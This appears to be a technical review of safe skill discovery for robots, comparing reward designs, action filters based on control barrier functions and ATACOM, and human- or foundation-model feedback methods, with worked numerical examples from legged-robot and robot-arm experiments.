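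The last row also shows a weakness, because an arm that never touches the cube already earns more than half the maximum reward, which does little to encourage contact. Cathomen and colleagues had a related problem with their walking robot, which was hard to train from scratch with norm matching. They start with METRA's reward and blend in norm matching as the robot's movements line up with z, switching over completely when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.7. An arm might need the same schedule, in which case it would learn extreme skills before moderate ones.

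Norm matching controls how far the cube moves but not where it ends up. If the cube starts 10 cm from the edge and z specifies a 30 cm move toward it, earning the full reward still requires pushing the cube off the table. The reward also has no force term, so an arm can press the cube hard into the table and still earn the maximum by moving it at the right speed.

The distance constraint also does not cap real movement. It prevents the encoder from exaggerating distances but allows it to shrink them. With an encoder that halves every distance, a cube that moves 0.6 m when z specifies 0.3 m would earn full reward. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge that all the skills could cover very large real distances without violating the constraint. They say this did not happen in practice because the robot's other rewards favored standing still over violent motion.

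They also acknowledge another problem with the Euclidean distance. The state includes the joint angles, so a robot can change its state a lot at every step by shaking its joints, which loosens the constraint without moving the robot anywhere. On an arm, a shaking wrist could let the encoder exaggerate a tiny movement of the cube. Restricting the encoder to the cube's position would prevent this, and Park and colleagues' Fetch experiments suggest that most discovery rewards need this restriction on an arm anyway.

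### How much the extra penalties contribute

The other rewards on ANYmal include penalties for knocking the body, thighs or shanks against something, for exceeding joint speed limits, for jerky actions and for using energy. The robot also loses reward for tilting or straying from its normal height. Atanassov and colleagues describe these rewards as "not crucial" for learning diverse behaviours, but say in their appendix that they are necessary for a successful deployment on hardware. Both can be true, because a set of skills can be diverse without being fit for a real robot.

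They tested the claim by taking rewards away:

| Training set-up | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Discovery reward only | Falling down and rolling around |
| Episode also ends if the body touches the ground | Walking |
| Reward for keeping hips and shanks clear as well | Better walking, but less stable than with all the rewards |
| All the rewards | Stable walking at many speeds |

Norm matching alone did not produce safe skills. Ending the episode when the robot fell made the largest difference, although that rule is itself a hand-written safety measure. Atanassov and colleagues explain that getting up again is very hard for ANYmal, so a policy that learns to lie down early rarely learns to walk.

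Ending the episode at a violation should work better with norm matching than with LSD. A norm-matching reward is always positive, so an episode that ends at step 60 of 300 loses up to 240 units of later reward. LSD rewards only displacement, and a cube that has just flown off the table has already produced it. An arm trained with norm matching could therefore lose substantial reward by dropping its cube. Nobody appears to have tried this on an arm.

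### A repertoire built from safe states

URSA, the method of Grillotti and colleagues, also gives each skill something to match, but the target is an average over time instead of a displacement. The robot's features might record which feet are on the ground. A z of (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) then describes a limping gait in which the left feet are down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%. The policy solves

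$$\max_{\pi}\;V(s,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad C(s,z)\le0$$

Here V is the expected return from an ordinary reward, (1 − γ)ψ is the discounted average of the features, δ is the permitted mismatch, and C is a cost critic's estimate for this state and skill. In the main experiment the ordinary reward is for walking forwards, so URSA still uses a task reward.

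An average is a useful target for manipulation. If the features were the cube's position, a skill whose target was a spot near the edge would require the cube to stay there. A cube that passed over the spot on its way to the floor would not meet the target.

Like SASD, URSA uses Lagrange multipliers, but instead of a single λ it trains networks that output multipliers between 0 and 1 for each state and skill. A dangerous skill can therefore have a high safety multiplier without making the safe skills more cautious. When the safety multiplier reaches 1, the policy ignores the reward and the target and only reduces the cost.

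A robot can meet the safety constraint even if it spends some of its time in unsafe states, because the constraint applies to the average cost. Each state has an upright score, and states that score above 0.7 count as safe. A state's cost is 0.7 minus its score, so safe states have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. Suppose the score is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it has fallen. Each step then has a cost of −0.3 if the robot is standing and 0.7 if it is lying down. Ignoring discounting, a robot that lies down 30% of the time and stands upright for the rest has an average cost of zero, so it meets the constraint.

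In a second experiment, where the robot learned to follow commanded speeds, Grillotti and colleagues set the cost of safe states to zero instead. Good posture then cannot offset unsafe states, and the constraint allows none. This form is clearly better for a robot arm, because an hour of gentle handling does not make up for one smashed glass.

The other safeguard is to draw targets from a repertoire of 4,096 feature vectors, to which URSA adds a new vector only if the robot was in a safe state at that moment. Once the repertoire is full, each new entry replaces the vector closest to its nearest neighbour, which keeps the collection spread out. To choose a skill, the algorithm picks a stored vector at random and adds Gaussian noise.

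This noise can move a target back into an unsafe region. With two features and 4,096 entries, the noise's standard deviation is a quarter of the repertoire's spread along each axis. If the features were a cube's position and the stored positions covered a square table evenly, about 11% of the targets would lie beyond the table's edge. The cost critic would have to stop the arm from pursuing them.

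The check also tests only one state at a time. A box sliding towards the edge at 2 m/s is still within reach, so its position would enter the repertoire. This matters less than it would under LSD, since the position may be safe for a box at rest. Testing single states is a bigger problem when the features include speed. Grillotti and colleagues found that the robot tracked high target speeds poorly, probably because it could reach some of them briefly but not sustain them.

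### What five hours on a real robot showed

URSA learns directly on the Unitree A1. The robot acts 20 times a second and changes skill every 250 steps, so it can make about 1,440 attempts in five hours. That is fewer than three attempts for each of the 512 distinct skills URSA is meant to learn. Most of the practice takes place in a learned model of the robot's dynamics, which predicts 15 steps at a time.

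In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as wide a range of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints or whole legs and gave the robot eight attempts to find a skill in its repertoire that still worked. URSA did better than all the comparison methods in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real-world cases, though the real-world results come from only two training runs. When whole legs were disabled in simulation, a comparison method with eight skills, all moving the robot forward at close to the best possible speed, often did better than URSA with its more varied repertoire.

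None of these tests measures safety. Grillotti and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell or how URSA performs without the cost critic. The ordinary reward already favours an upright posture and rewards forward speed only when the upright score exceeds 0.7, so it strongly encourages staying upright even without the critic. The experiment shows that a robot can discover skills on hardware for five hours, but not how much of its safety came from the constraint.

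Someone also had to carry the robot back whenever it left its arena. Similarly, an arm would need someone to return its cube whenever it lost it. If that happened in one attempt out of ten, a person would have to return the cube about 144 times in five hours.

### A different reward for each part of the state

Cathomen and colleagues observe that a distance reward suits some quantities better than others. A robot's position on open ground has no limit, so METRA can keep pushing it outwards. Tilt is limited, so they prefer DIAYN for it, which only requires that an observer can tell the skills apart. They therefore divide the state into *factors*, such as position, turning rate, height and tilt, each with its own part of z and its own discovery reward. The division comes from *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose method,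 DUSDi, uses a DIAYN-style reward for every factor.

The full reward adds two kinds of safety term:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i r_i+\lambda_{N+1}r_{\text{style}}+r_{\text{reg}}$$

The term r_reg penalizes high torques and exceeded joint limits in every skill. The style reward favours standing still in a stable posture and heavily penalizes touching anything with the body, thighs or shanks. The algorithm draws the weights λ at random during training and gives them to the policy as an input, so an operator can later raise the style weight to make the robot behave more calmly. The weights are not Lagrange multipliers here. As in SLIM, each reward has its own critic.

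The style reward reduced unwanted contacts on a simulated ANYmal. These are averages over five training runs:

| Share of steps with an unwanted contact | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Shanks | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Thighs | 4.04% | 0.03% |

The robot's movements also matched the commanded skills better, so the penalty did not make the skills harder to tell apart. But the matching score doesn't measure how far the robot moved, and a robot rewarded for standing still may have moved less.

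A navigation test gives stronger evidence that the choice of discovery reward affects safety. A second policy had 30 seconds to guide the robot over rough ground to a point up to 15 m away. All the skills came from training with the same style reward and joint penalties, and only the discovery rewards differed:

| Discovery reward | Reached the goal | Body hit something | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
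| DIAYN, undivided state | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| DIAYN for position and turning | 4% | 0.1% | 96% |
| METRA, undivided state | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| METRA for position and turning | 9% | 59% | 32% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 80% | 1% | 19% |

DIAYN's skills were safe because they hardly took the robot anywhere. METRA's skills took it farther but often ended in a collision. The mixture was both safe and useful, and came close to a hand-designed controller, which reached the goal in 87% of attempts and collided in 5%. The results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points on the mixture's success rate. Cathomen and colleagues also do not examine why METRA's skills collided so often. Even so, changing the reward for one factor while keeping the penalties the same made a large difference.

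### Symmetry and switching

ANYmal's left and right sides mirror each other, and so do its front and back. Cathomen and colleagues use this by adding mirrored copies of each recorded step to the training data, with z mirrored to match. The skills became more regular; for example, the robot learned to turn equally well in both directions. But training was no faster, and the METRA skills often matched their commands less well. The mirrored data also stopped the robot from learning to lift individual feet. A two-armed robot such as AMBIDEX could use left-right symmetry in the same way. An engineer who found one unsafe skill would then know to check its mirror image, which would make inspection easier but wouldn't make either skill safer.

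When training kept the skill variable z the same for a whole episode, the robot tended to continue its first skill even after an operator commanded another. Such a robot would also ignore a command to switch to a safer skill. Changing z several times per episode solved the problem, and both arm studies already do this.

### Pushing a box

Cathomen and colleagues also placed a 10 kg box, half a metre wide, beside the simulated robot and made the box's position and orientation another factor. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to manipulation. The robot seldom learned to walk to the box, so it rarely received the reward for moving the box. Two kinds of bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations did not help.

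The researchers then froze a set of walking skills and trained a second policy with METRA's reward on the box's position. The robot now moved the box effectively, but by running into it. They call the collisions unsafe for real-world use and note that the walking skills were learned without a box. Bringing a 10 kg box to 1 m/s in 20 ms takes an average force of 500 N, five times the AMBIDEX limit.

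Factors would be easy to define for the Panda scene: one for the cube, one for the hand and perhaps one for the joints. The joints have limits, which suggests using DIAYN for them. The table's edges suggest DIAYN for the cube too, but DIAYN barely moved the cube when it was given the whole state. DUSDi partly addresses this by training a second network to predict the cube's part of z from everything except the cube, and reducing the robot's reward when the prediction is good. The arm then gets less reward for posture that reveals the skill, and has a stronger incentive to move the cube.

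Giving each arm of AMBIDEX its own factor would be riskier, because two hands holding a box between them must move together. If the algorithm draws a separate z for each arm, many combinations will pull the hands apart and drop the box.

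## Blocking unsafe actions before they are executed

Rewards and penalties affect what a policy learns, but once training ends, the robot carries out whatever the policy commands. An *action filter* is software between the policy and the robot that checks each command and replaces any that would lead to a violation. The filter can do this from the first step of training.

### A speed limit that tightens near the edge

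Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety indicator only marks a state as safe or unsafe, whereas h measures how much room is left. For a hand moving above a table, h can be the distance to the edge in metres. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the hand approaches the edge at speed v, then ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and 0.1 m left, the hand may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At 5 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the edge it is zero. A hand that always moves at the limit is 1.4 cm from the edge after one second and 2 mm from it after two, but never crosses it.

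*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual filter, which picks the permitted action nearest to the policy's choice:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(s,u)\ge-\alpha h(s)$$

Suppose the hand is 0.1 m from the edge, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the edge and 0.3 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. Stopping the hand would also satisfy the condition, but it would change the command by 0.58 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s. If the policy had commanded only 0.1 m/s towards the edge, the filter would not have changed the command.

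α determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for controllers that act at intervals, in which h may shrink by at most a fraction s of its current value per step. With s = 1, the hand only has to be on the table at the next step. At 0.1 m from the edge, with 20 ms steps, that would permit 5 m/s, far too fast for an arm to stop in time. With s = 0.04, the limit is again 0.2 m/s.

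*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the basic condition works only if the action directly affects ḣ. Velocity commands do, but acceleration commands do not, because the hand's current speed already determines ḣ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) solves this by including speed in the limit. In the example, the new barrier function is 2h − v. A hand 0.1 m from the edge and moving towards it at 0.2 m/s is exactly at this limit, and has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more to stay within it.

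Even then, the hand stays on the table only if it moves as the model predicts. If it drifts towards the edge up to 0.02 m/s faster than commanded, the filter can guarantee only that ḣ ≥ −2h − 0.02, which lets the hand move up to 1 cm past the edge. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. A designer who knows the size of the error can place the limit 1 cm inside the real edge to allow for it.

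### A hand that keeps hold of the object

*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (Doan, Arita and colleagues, 2026) used a filter to stop a simulated Shadow Hand from dropping objects. The experiments ran 96 copies of the scene in Isaac Lab, with gravity pulling the object away from the palm so that the fingertips had to hold it.

The action set comes from an existing theory of grasping. Each fingertip presses towards a weighted centre of all the fingertips, which balances the forces on the object. Damping slows the joints. To move or turn the object, the controller adds fingertip forces in proportion to the remaining error. The policy chooses only the strength of these added forces and cannot directly command a finger to open.

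A strong added force could still cancel a finger's grip. Doan and colleagues therefore set two limits on the inward force F_i of each finger:

$$h_{\min,i}=F_i-F_{\min}\ge0,\qquad h_{\max,i}=F_{\max}-F_i\ge0$$

The lower force limit keeps the finger in contact, and the upper limit prevents it from squeezing too hard. The filter predicts the next force from the joint torques, using a simple model of a finger at rest. It then makes the smallest weighted change to the policy's action that keeps every predicted force within the limits. This corresponds to s = 1 in the step-by-step version above, since the limits only have to hold at the next step.

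Suppose the minimum force is 1 N, the basic grip applies 2 N, and each unit of added strength reduces the inward force by 0.5 N. If the policy outputs a strength of 4, the finger would press with 0 N and lose its grip, so the filter reduces the strength to 2, which leaves 1 N. The filter can always reduce the strength to zero, where the hand only holds the object. The program also allows a violation with a very large penalty, so that it always has a solution.

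In the first comparison, three fingers moved an object to a series of target positions. The hand had to come within 2.5 mm of each target and stay there for 1.5 seconds. With the filter, it never dropped the object during training and eventually reached about 44 targets in a row, out of a maximum of 50. Doan and colleagues then replaced the filter with penalties, in three versions:

- With the original penalties, the hand quickly reached about 33 targets in a row, but learning then became unstable. It also dropped more objects.
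- Tripling the penalty for a drop made drops less frequent but did not stabilise learning.
- Giving future rewards more weight stabilised learning but slowed it, and the hand reached only about 15 targets in a row by the end.

With penalties, the hand also learned to quickly release the object and catch it again, and to change its grip in an unstable way. Neither behaviour ever appeared with the filter. Both can bring an object close to its target without incurring the drop penalty, as long as the hand regains its hold. If a catch fails once in 50 attempts and the hand needs one catch per target, its chance of reaching 50 targets in a row is 36%. The filter blocks the release because a finger that has let go presses with less than the minimum force.

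In another comparison, four fingers turned an object. This time Doan and colleagues removed the grasping theory as well as the filter, so the policy had to learn everything from scratch. They tried two tolerances, with a slightly longer time limit for the looser one:

| Method | Drops, within 0.1 rad | Targets in a row | Drops, within 0.4 rad | Targets in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping theory and filter | 0 | Over 42 | 0 | 50 |
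| From scratch | 3,138 | 0.8 | 12,317 | About 8 |
| From scratch, no gravity | 1,282 | 2.1 | 4,880 | About 22 |

Without gravity, an object counts as dropped if it moves out of the fingers' reach. The differences are large, but the grasping theory may account for much of them. The comparison with the penalty versions is better evidence for the filter, because those versions also used the theory.

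Doan and colleagues chose the skills in advance (holding, moving or turning an object) and wrote rewards for reaching the targets, so the hand did not discover these skills itself. They acknowledge that the restricted action set limits exploration and that they have not tested the method on a real hand. A discovery algorithm confined to these actions could find new ways to shift an object within the grip, but it could not learn to put the object down or pass it to another hand.

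### Changing what the policy's commands mean

A barrier filter corrects a command after the policy has chosen it. ATACOM, a method by Liu and colleagues, instead translates every possible policy output into a safe movement.

It first turns the limit into an equation. If k(s) ≤ 0 describes the safe states, ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ, which measures the room left:

$$k(s)+\mu=0,\qquad\mu\ge0$$

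The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. At each step, the algorithm computes the directions that lie along the surface, and the policy's output specifies a movement in those directions. The algorithm also makes the slack change more slowly as it approaches zero, which slows the robot near the limit.

For a hand that moves in one dimension, the translated speed is

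$$v=\frac{a(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+a(\mu)^2}}\;u$$

where u is the policy's output and a(μ) is a function that grows with the distance left. Take a(μ) = 10μ, with μ in metres. If the policy asks for 0.5 m/s, the hand moves at 0.35 m/s when it is 10 cm from the edge, at 0.05 m/s when it is 1 cm away, and not at all at the edge.

The proof of safety assumes that a model of the dynamics is known, that the action has a linear effect in that model, that the limits are smooth, and that an available action can always counteract drift towards a limit. It also assumes that the robot is never at more limits at once than it has independent controls, so an arm with seven joints can be at no more than seven. Finally, it assumes continuous control, which in practice means frequent commands.

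Liu and colleagues tested the method on air hockey with a KUKA arm. The 21 limits covered the joint angles, the height of the links and the boundaries of the table. In simulation with an accurate model, about 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors. Violations were generally more frequent when the model overestimated how fast the robot could move, because the arm could not carry out the commands.

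The method also worked on a real arm. A policy trained in simulation to send a puck across a table scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. After 3,000 more episodes on the real robot, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. The largest constraint violation during the evaluations stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that a robot can learn on hardware while respecting its own limits, although those limits did not apply to the puck.

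Such limits are hard to write as formulas when the surroundings have complicated shapes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a problem with learning the limit itself during training. Whenever the limit changes, the same policy output produces a different movement, so training fails unless the algorithm accounts for the change.

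### Letting the arm retreat

ATACOM slows movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. In the example, a hand 1 cm from the edge would retreat at only 0.05 m/s when the policy asked for 0.5 m/s. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies ATACOM to ignore any limit that the chosen action would move the robot away from, so the hand can retreat at the full 0.5 m/s.

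Simulated experiments tested directional constraints on a small drone, the KUKA arm and a three-joint planar arm, with 15 random seeds per experiment. The constraints sped up learning and generally improved final performance. Violations were similarly frequent or less frequent, except early in training, when the robot moved more freely. On the KUKA arm, the faster movements could cause small violations because the model left out the joint torques and the low-level controller. In a variant that learned its limits from data, directional constraints had no clear effect when the planar arm was controlled by acceleration.

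The assumptions are nearly the same as for ATACOM. The translation must also preserve the direction of an action, or the algorithm could switch off a limit the robot is approaching.

Directional constraints could matter more for skill discovery than for air hockey. Rewarding distance drives the arm towards its limits in many skills, and an arm that retreats slowly would waste much of each episode near them.

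### Ending the episode

Ending an episode at the first violation is a simpler method. It needs only a way to detect the violation and reset the scene, not a model of the dynamics. The unsafe action is still executed, but the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. If the policy earns 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and 240 steps remain, it loses about 91 in discounted reward.

This works only if the lost reward is positive. The reward for Kim and colleagues' second policy was the negative of the box's distance to its target. If a box stays 0.3 m from the target for 240 steps, the discounted total reward is about −27. If losing the box ended the episode, the policy could avoid this negative reward by knocking the box off the table. The designer would have to add a larger penalty for losing the box or make the reward positive.

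Discovery rewards differ in how much a policy loses when an episode ends early. DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the policy usually loses reward if the episode ends early. Under LSD, it loses little once the cube has left the table.

Ending an episode early also has no effect on risky behaviour that happens to succeed. Doan and colleagues ended episodes when the object left the fingers' reach, yet the hand still learned to release and catch it. Policies that learned from scratch dropped objects thousands of times under the same rule. Ending the episode after a fall was much more effective on Atanassov and colleagues' walking robot, perhaps because a fall soon follows the mistake that causes it.

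### Would a filter work for discovered skills?

A filter applies the same limits for every skill z, so it still constrains a single dangerous skill in a repertoire of mostly safe ones. It can also stay in place when a second policy starts choosing skills, including in sequences that never occurred in training. A penalty can do neither after training. Filters would be particularly valuable for discovery on a real arm, where a violation during training can cause damage.

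The robot's own joint limits are the easiest case, because engineers usually have a good model of how the joints move. Objects are harder. A box that has left the hand no longer responds to the robot's actions, so the filter must act before the release. For a box with speed v and distance d to the edge of the workspace, a suitable barrier function is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2\mu_f g}$$

where μ_f is the coefficient of friction and the fraction is the distance the box will slide. With 50 cm available and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the filter can allow a release at up to 1.7 m/s. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the box slides 74 cm and leaves the workspace.

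Besides friction, abrupt changes in the equations of motion cause problems. Zhang and colleagues explain that these changes occur when a robot goes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding, and that a single barrier function often stops being valid as a result. Force limits are also harder to enforce than position limits because they depend on the type of contact and on higher derivatives of the robot's position.

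Limits can also conflict. In the earlier example, a 100 N force limit allowed AMBIDEX's hands to lift at most about 6 kg. If they are already holding a 7 kg box, a filter that enforces this limit and forbids dropping the box has no action it can permit. The motors' limited braking can cause the same problem. A hand moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop, so it can't stop in time if it is 5 cm from the edge.

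*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for when such conflicts occur. The results apply to linear systems, so they don't cover most contact. Other methods still choose an action when no safe one exists. Doan and colleagues' filter allows a violation but penalizes it, and ATACOM finds the action that comes closest to satisfying its equations. The robot can then keep moving, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

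Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in a simple simulation of a robot among ten moving obstacles, which followed fixed paths and could move as fast as the robot. Even when the robot knew the obstacles' exact speeds, it reached its target without a collision in only 90% of episodes. The collisions occurred when several limits applied at once and no available action satisfied them all. When the robot had to estimate the speeds from noisy positions, the success rate fell to 64%.

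A policy trained with a filter may also be unsafe without it. Suppose the filter reduces every command above 0.2 m/s to 0.2. The policy then earns the same reward for commanding 0.5 m/s as for commanding 0.2, so training doesn't teach it to choose the lower speed. If it commands 0.5 m/s after an engineer removes the filter, the hand moves at that speed. ATACOM's policy is similarly dependent, since its outputs make sense only after translation. Liu et al. and Doan et al. keep their safety layers in place after training and report no test without them. Penalizing the policy for the size of each correction might teach it to stay within the limits on its own.

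A filter also leaves the discovery reward unchanged. Under LSD, a skill that pushes a cube towards the edge still earns the most reward by moving it as close as the filter allows. Many skills would therefore end up at the limit, where small errors in the model matter most. Norm matching or a wider safety margin could reduce this problem.

None of the arm or legged-robot discovery experiments described earlier used such a filter. SASD discourages unsafe actions but never blocks them, and SLIM relies on a safety reward. Zhang and colleagues' survey likewise lists SASD among methods that learn a policy, separately from barrier filters. These experiments therefore cannot show how much a filter would reduce coverage on an arm. Training LSD in the Panda scene with a filter on the joints and the hand, and comparing the results with SLIM's, would test this directly.

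## Using human feedback or pretrained models when limits are hard to write

Action filters, safety critics and safety rewards all depend on limits that someone has written down. The lists for AMBIDEX and the Panda cover joints, speeds and the workspace, but neither includes a rule against tipping a full cup over a laptop. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* raises this objection to SASD, whose users can only write limits based on what they know. It gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water on its back.

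Instead of writing limits, people can compare or label pieces of behaviour, or describe what they want and let a pretrained model score the robot's states. Nearly all the experiments use simulated robots that walk, run or drive, so their relevance to robot arms is partly inferred.

### Choosing the better of two movements

Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD) shows a person two short segments of behaviour, σ¹ and σ², and records which one the person prefers. A network then learns a reward r_human that predicts these choices:

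$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_{\text{human}}(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t r_{\text{human}}(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t r_{\text{human}}(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

If the network's totals for the two segments are 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person picks the other one, training moves the totals the opposite way. The policy is trained on a weighted sum of this reward and LSD's discovery reward:

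$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{human}}+(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

The algorithm keeps α at zero at first, because early movements are too incoherent for comparisons to be informative.

In the earlier example, with z pointing toward the floor, the reward was 0.40 if the cube stopped at the table's edge and 0.85 if it dropped to the floor. Suppose the learned reward, which is multiplied by α and added to this, totals 1 for the stop and −2 for the drop. With α = 0.2, the value in HaSD's experiments, the stop scores 0.60 and the drop 0.45. With α = 0.1, the drop scores higher, at 0.65 to the stop's 0.50.

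With α = −0.2, the drop scores 1.25 and the stop only 0.20, because the negative sign turns an accurate model of what people object to into a guide to harmful behaviour. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* warns that a negative α leads to skills contrary to human values, and the full version of the paper recommends always keeping it positive in applications.

A configurable version, α-HaSD, gives α to the policy as an input and trains it on values from 0 to 1, so a user can choose the balance after training. At α = 0, its skills resemble LSD's and ignore hazards. The trained policy therefore still contains unsafe skills, and a wrong setting of α is enough to produce them.

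A reward learned from comparisons also has no natural zero. If both segments have the same length, adding 5 to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted choices. When a cup breaks in both segments, the person can only choose the less bad one, and that choice doesn't show that both were unacceptable.

### Results with hazards and a box

In most of HaSD's experiments, a program replaces the human and compares segments using a hidden reward. The listed settings give a total of 1,280 comparisons in a simple two-dimensional room and 2,800 in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and obstacles.

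One Safety-Gymnasium task has four hazardous areas. The hidden reward increases with distance from the start and subtracts 100 for each step in a hazardous area. With two of the five robots, a point and a racing car, LSD explored widely but often entered the hazardous areas, and HaSD balanced exploration and safety better. With the other three, LSD hardly explored, so it caused little harm, and HaSD had to rely mostly on the learned reward.

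In the pushing task, HaSD moved a box to more parts of the room than LSD did, whichever robot was used. This suggests that feedback can make skills more useful, but gives little evidence that it makes them safer. The simulated person preferred whatever moved the box furthest, and the only penalty was for the robot passing through walls. On a table, the same preference would favour pushing the cube over the edge.

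A test in the two-dimensional room comes closer to the reuse of skills. A second policy had to reach random goals without any information about the hazards:

| Skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Learned reward first, diversity second | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by almost half and lost little performance, but its skills still led the robot through hazards.

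With only 40 comparisons, HaSD followed the preferences no better than LSD. The researchers also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, which was possible because each segment appeared as a drawing of the robot's path. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of the person. The results were similar to those from the hidden reward, but noisier.

### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

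Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replace comparisons with labels. Their method, SRSD, shows a person one segment at a time. The person marks it as irrelevant or names the type of behaviour, such as running or jumping. A network q learns to predict the labels, and part of z specifies which type c_z the robot should perform. The relevance reward is

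$$r_{\text{rel}}=\log\frac{\exp\big(q(c_z\mid s,a)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(q(c_j\mid s,a)\big)}$$

The reward is −0.11 if the network gives the requested type a probability of 0.9, and −2.3 if the probability is 0.1. SRSD adds this reward to those for diversity and exploration, and gives it more weight as labels accumulate.

Labels carry more information when there are many types of behaviour. To use comparisons, the algorithm has to pick a type, such as lifting, and ask which of two segments shows it better. The answer is informative only if one segment shows lifting and the other doesn't. A label names whichever type appears. If a share p of segments is irrelevant and K relevant types are equally common, Hussonnois and colleagues calculate the chance that a query is informative as

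$$P_{\text{label}}=1-p,\qquad P_{\text{comparison}}=\frac{1-p}{K}\Big(1-\frac{1-p}{K}\Big)$$

With p = 0.5 and two types, a label has a 50% chance of being useful and a comparison has a 19% chance. With 16 types, the chance for a label stays at 50%, but the chance for a comparison falls to 3%. At those rates, 1,400 labels give about 44 useful examples of each type, while 1,400 comparisons give fewer than three. The formula counts pairs in only one order. Counting both would double the comparison figures but leave the pattern unchanged.

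The advantage disappears if there is only one relevant type, and a plain division into safe and unsafe comes close to that. Labels may still suit safety better because "unsafe" has a fixed meaning, while the meaning of "worse than the other segment" depends on the other segment.

The tests support the calculation. In a two-dimensional room with 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 target sectors, HaSD's coverage became much worse with four or more sectors, while SRSD covered them more evenly. On four simulated walking and running robots, SRSD generally beat the other methods after the skills were trained further on particular tasks. Its lead over HaSD was less certain without this training.

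None of these tests measures safety. One of the robots, a two-legged "cheetah", learned backflips because they counted as relevant, although other researchers consider flipping dangerous for the same kind of robot.

SRSD could also hide new dangers, because it discards segments that its network predicts to be irrelevant. This filter raised the share of labels that went to relevant behaviour above 50% for every robot, including a hopper for which the share had been only 2%. But if the network misclassifies an unfamiliar accident as irrelevant, the person labelling segments may never see it. A method aimed at unforeseen dangers should show people more unfamiliar segments.

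### Describing the behaviour to a pretrained model

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, use a model trained on large amounts of text or images instead of a person. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's discovery reward by a score for the state the robot reaches:

$$r=f(s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z,\qquad f(s')=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }s'\text{ is desirable}\\ \rho&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

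The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 in the main experiments.

When the state is a list of numbers, Yang and colleagues describe the list to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short program that computes the score. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90°. An engineer can read and correct such a program, so this version is a quick way to draft a written limit.

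One method scores image states with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares each image with two descriptions, such as "the simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "the simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score is 1 if the image matches the desirable description better.

In both versions of FoG, someone has to name the danger first. FoG therefore helps with dangers that are easy to describe but hard to write as a formula, and much less with dangers nobody has thought of.

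Given numerical states as input, METRA's cheetah rolled over more than half the time, while FoG's learned to move without rolling. Given images, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes, while FoG had the lowest rate of the seven methods and explored about as widely as METRA. The cheetah flipped in over 35% of episodes with the method from *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), which trains a classifier on videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that this classifier had learned to recognise the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture. They gave the method only images, whereas the original version also used numerical states.

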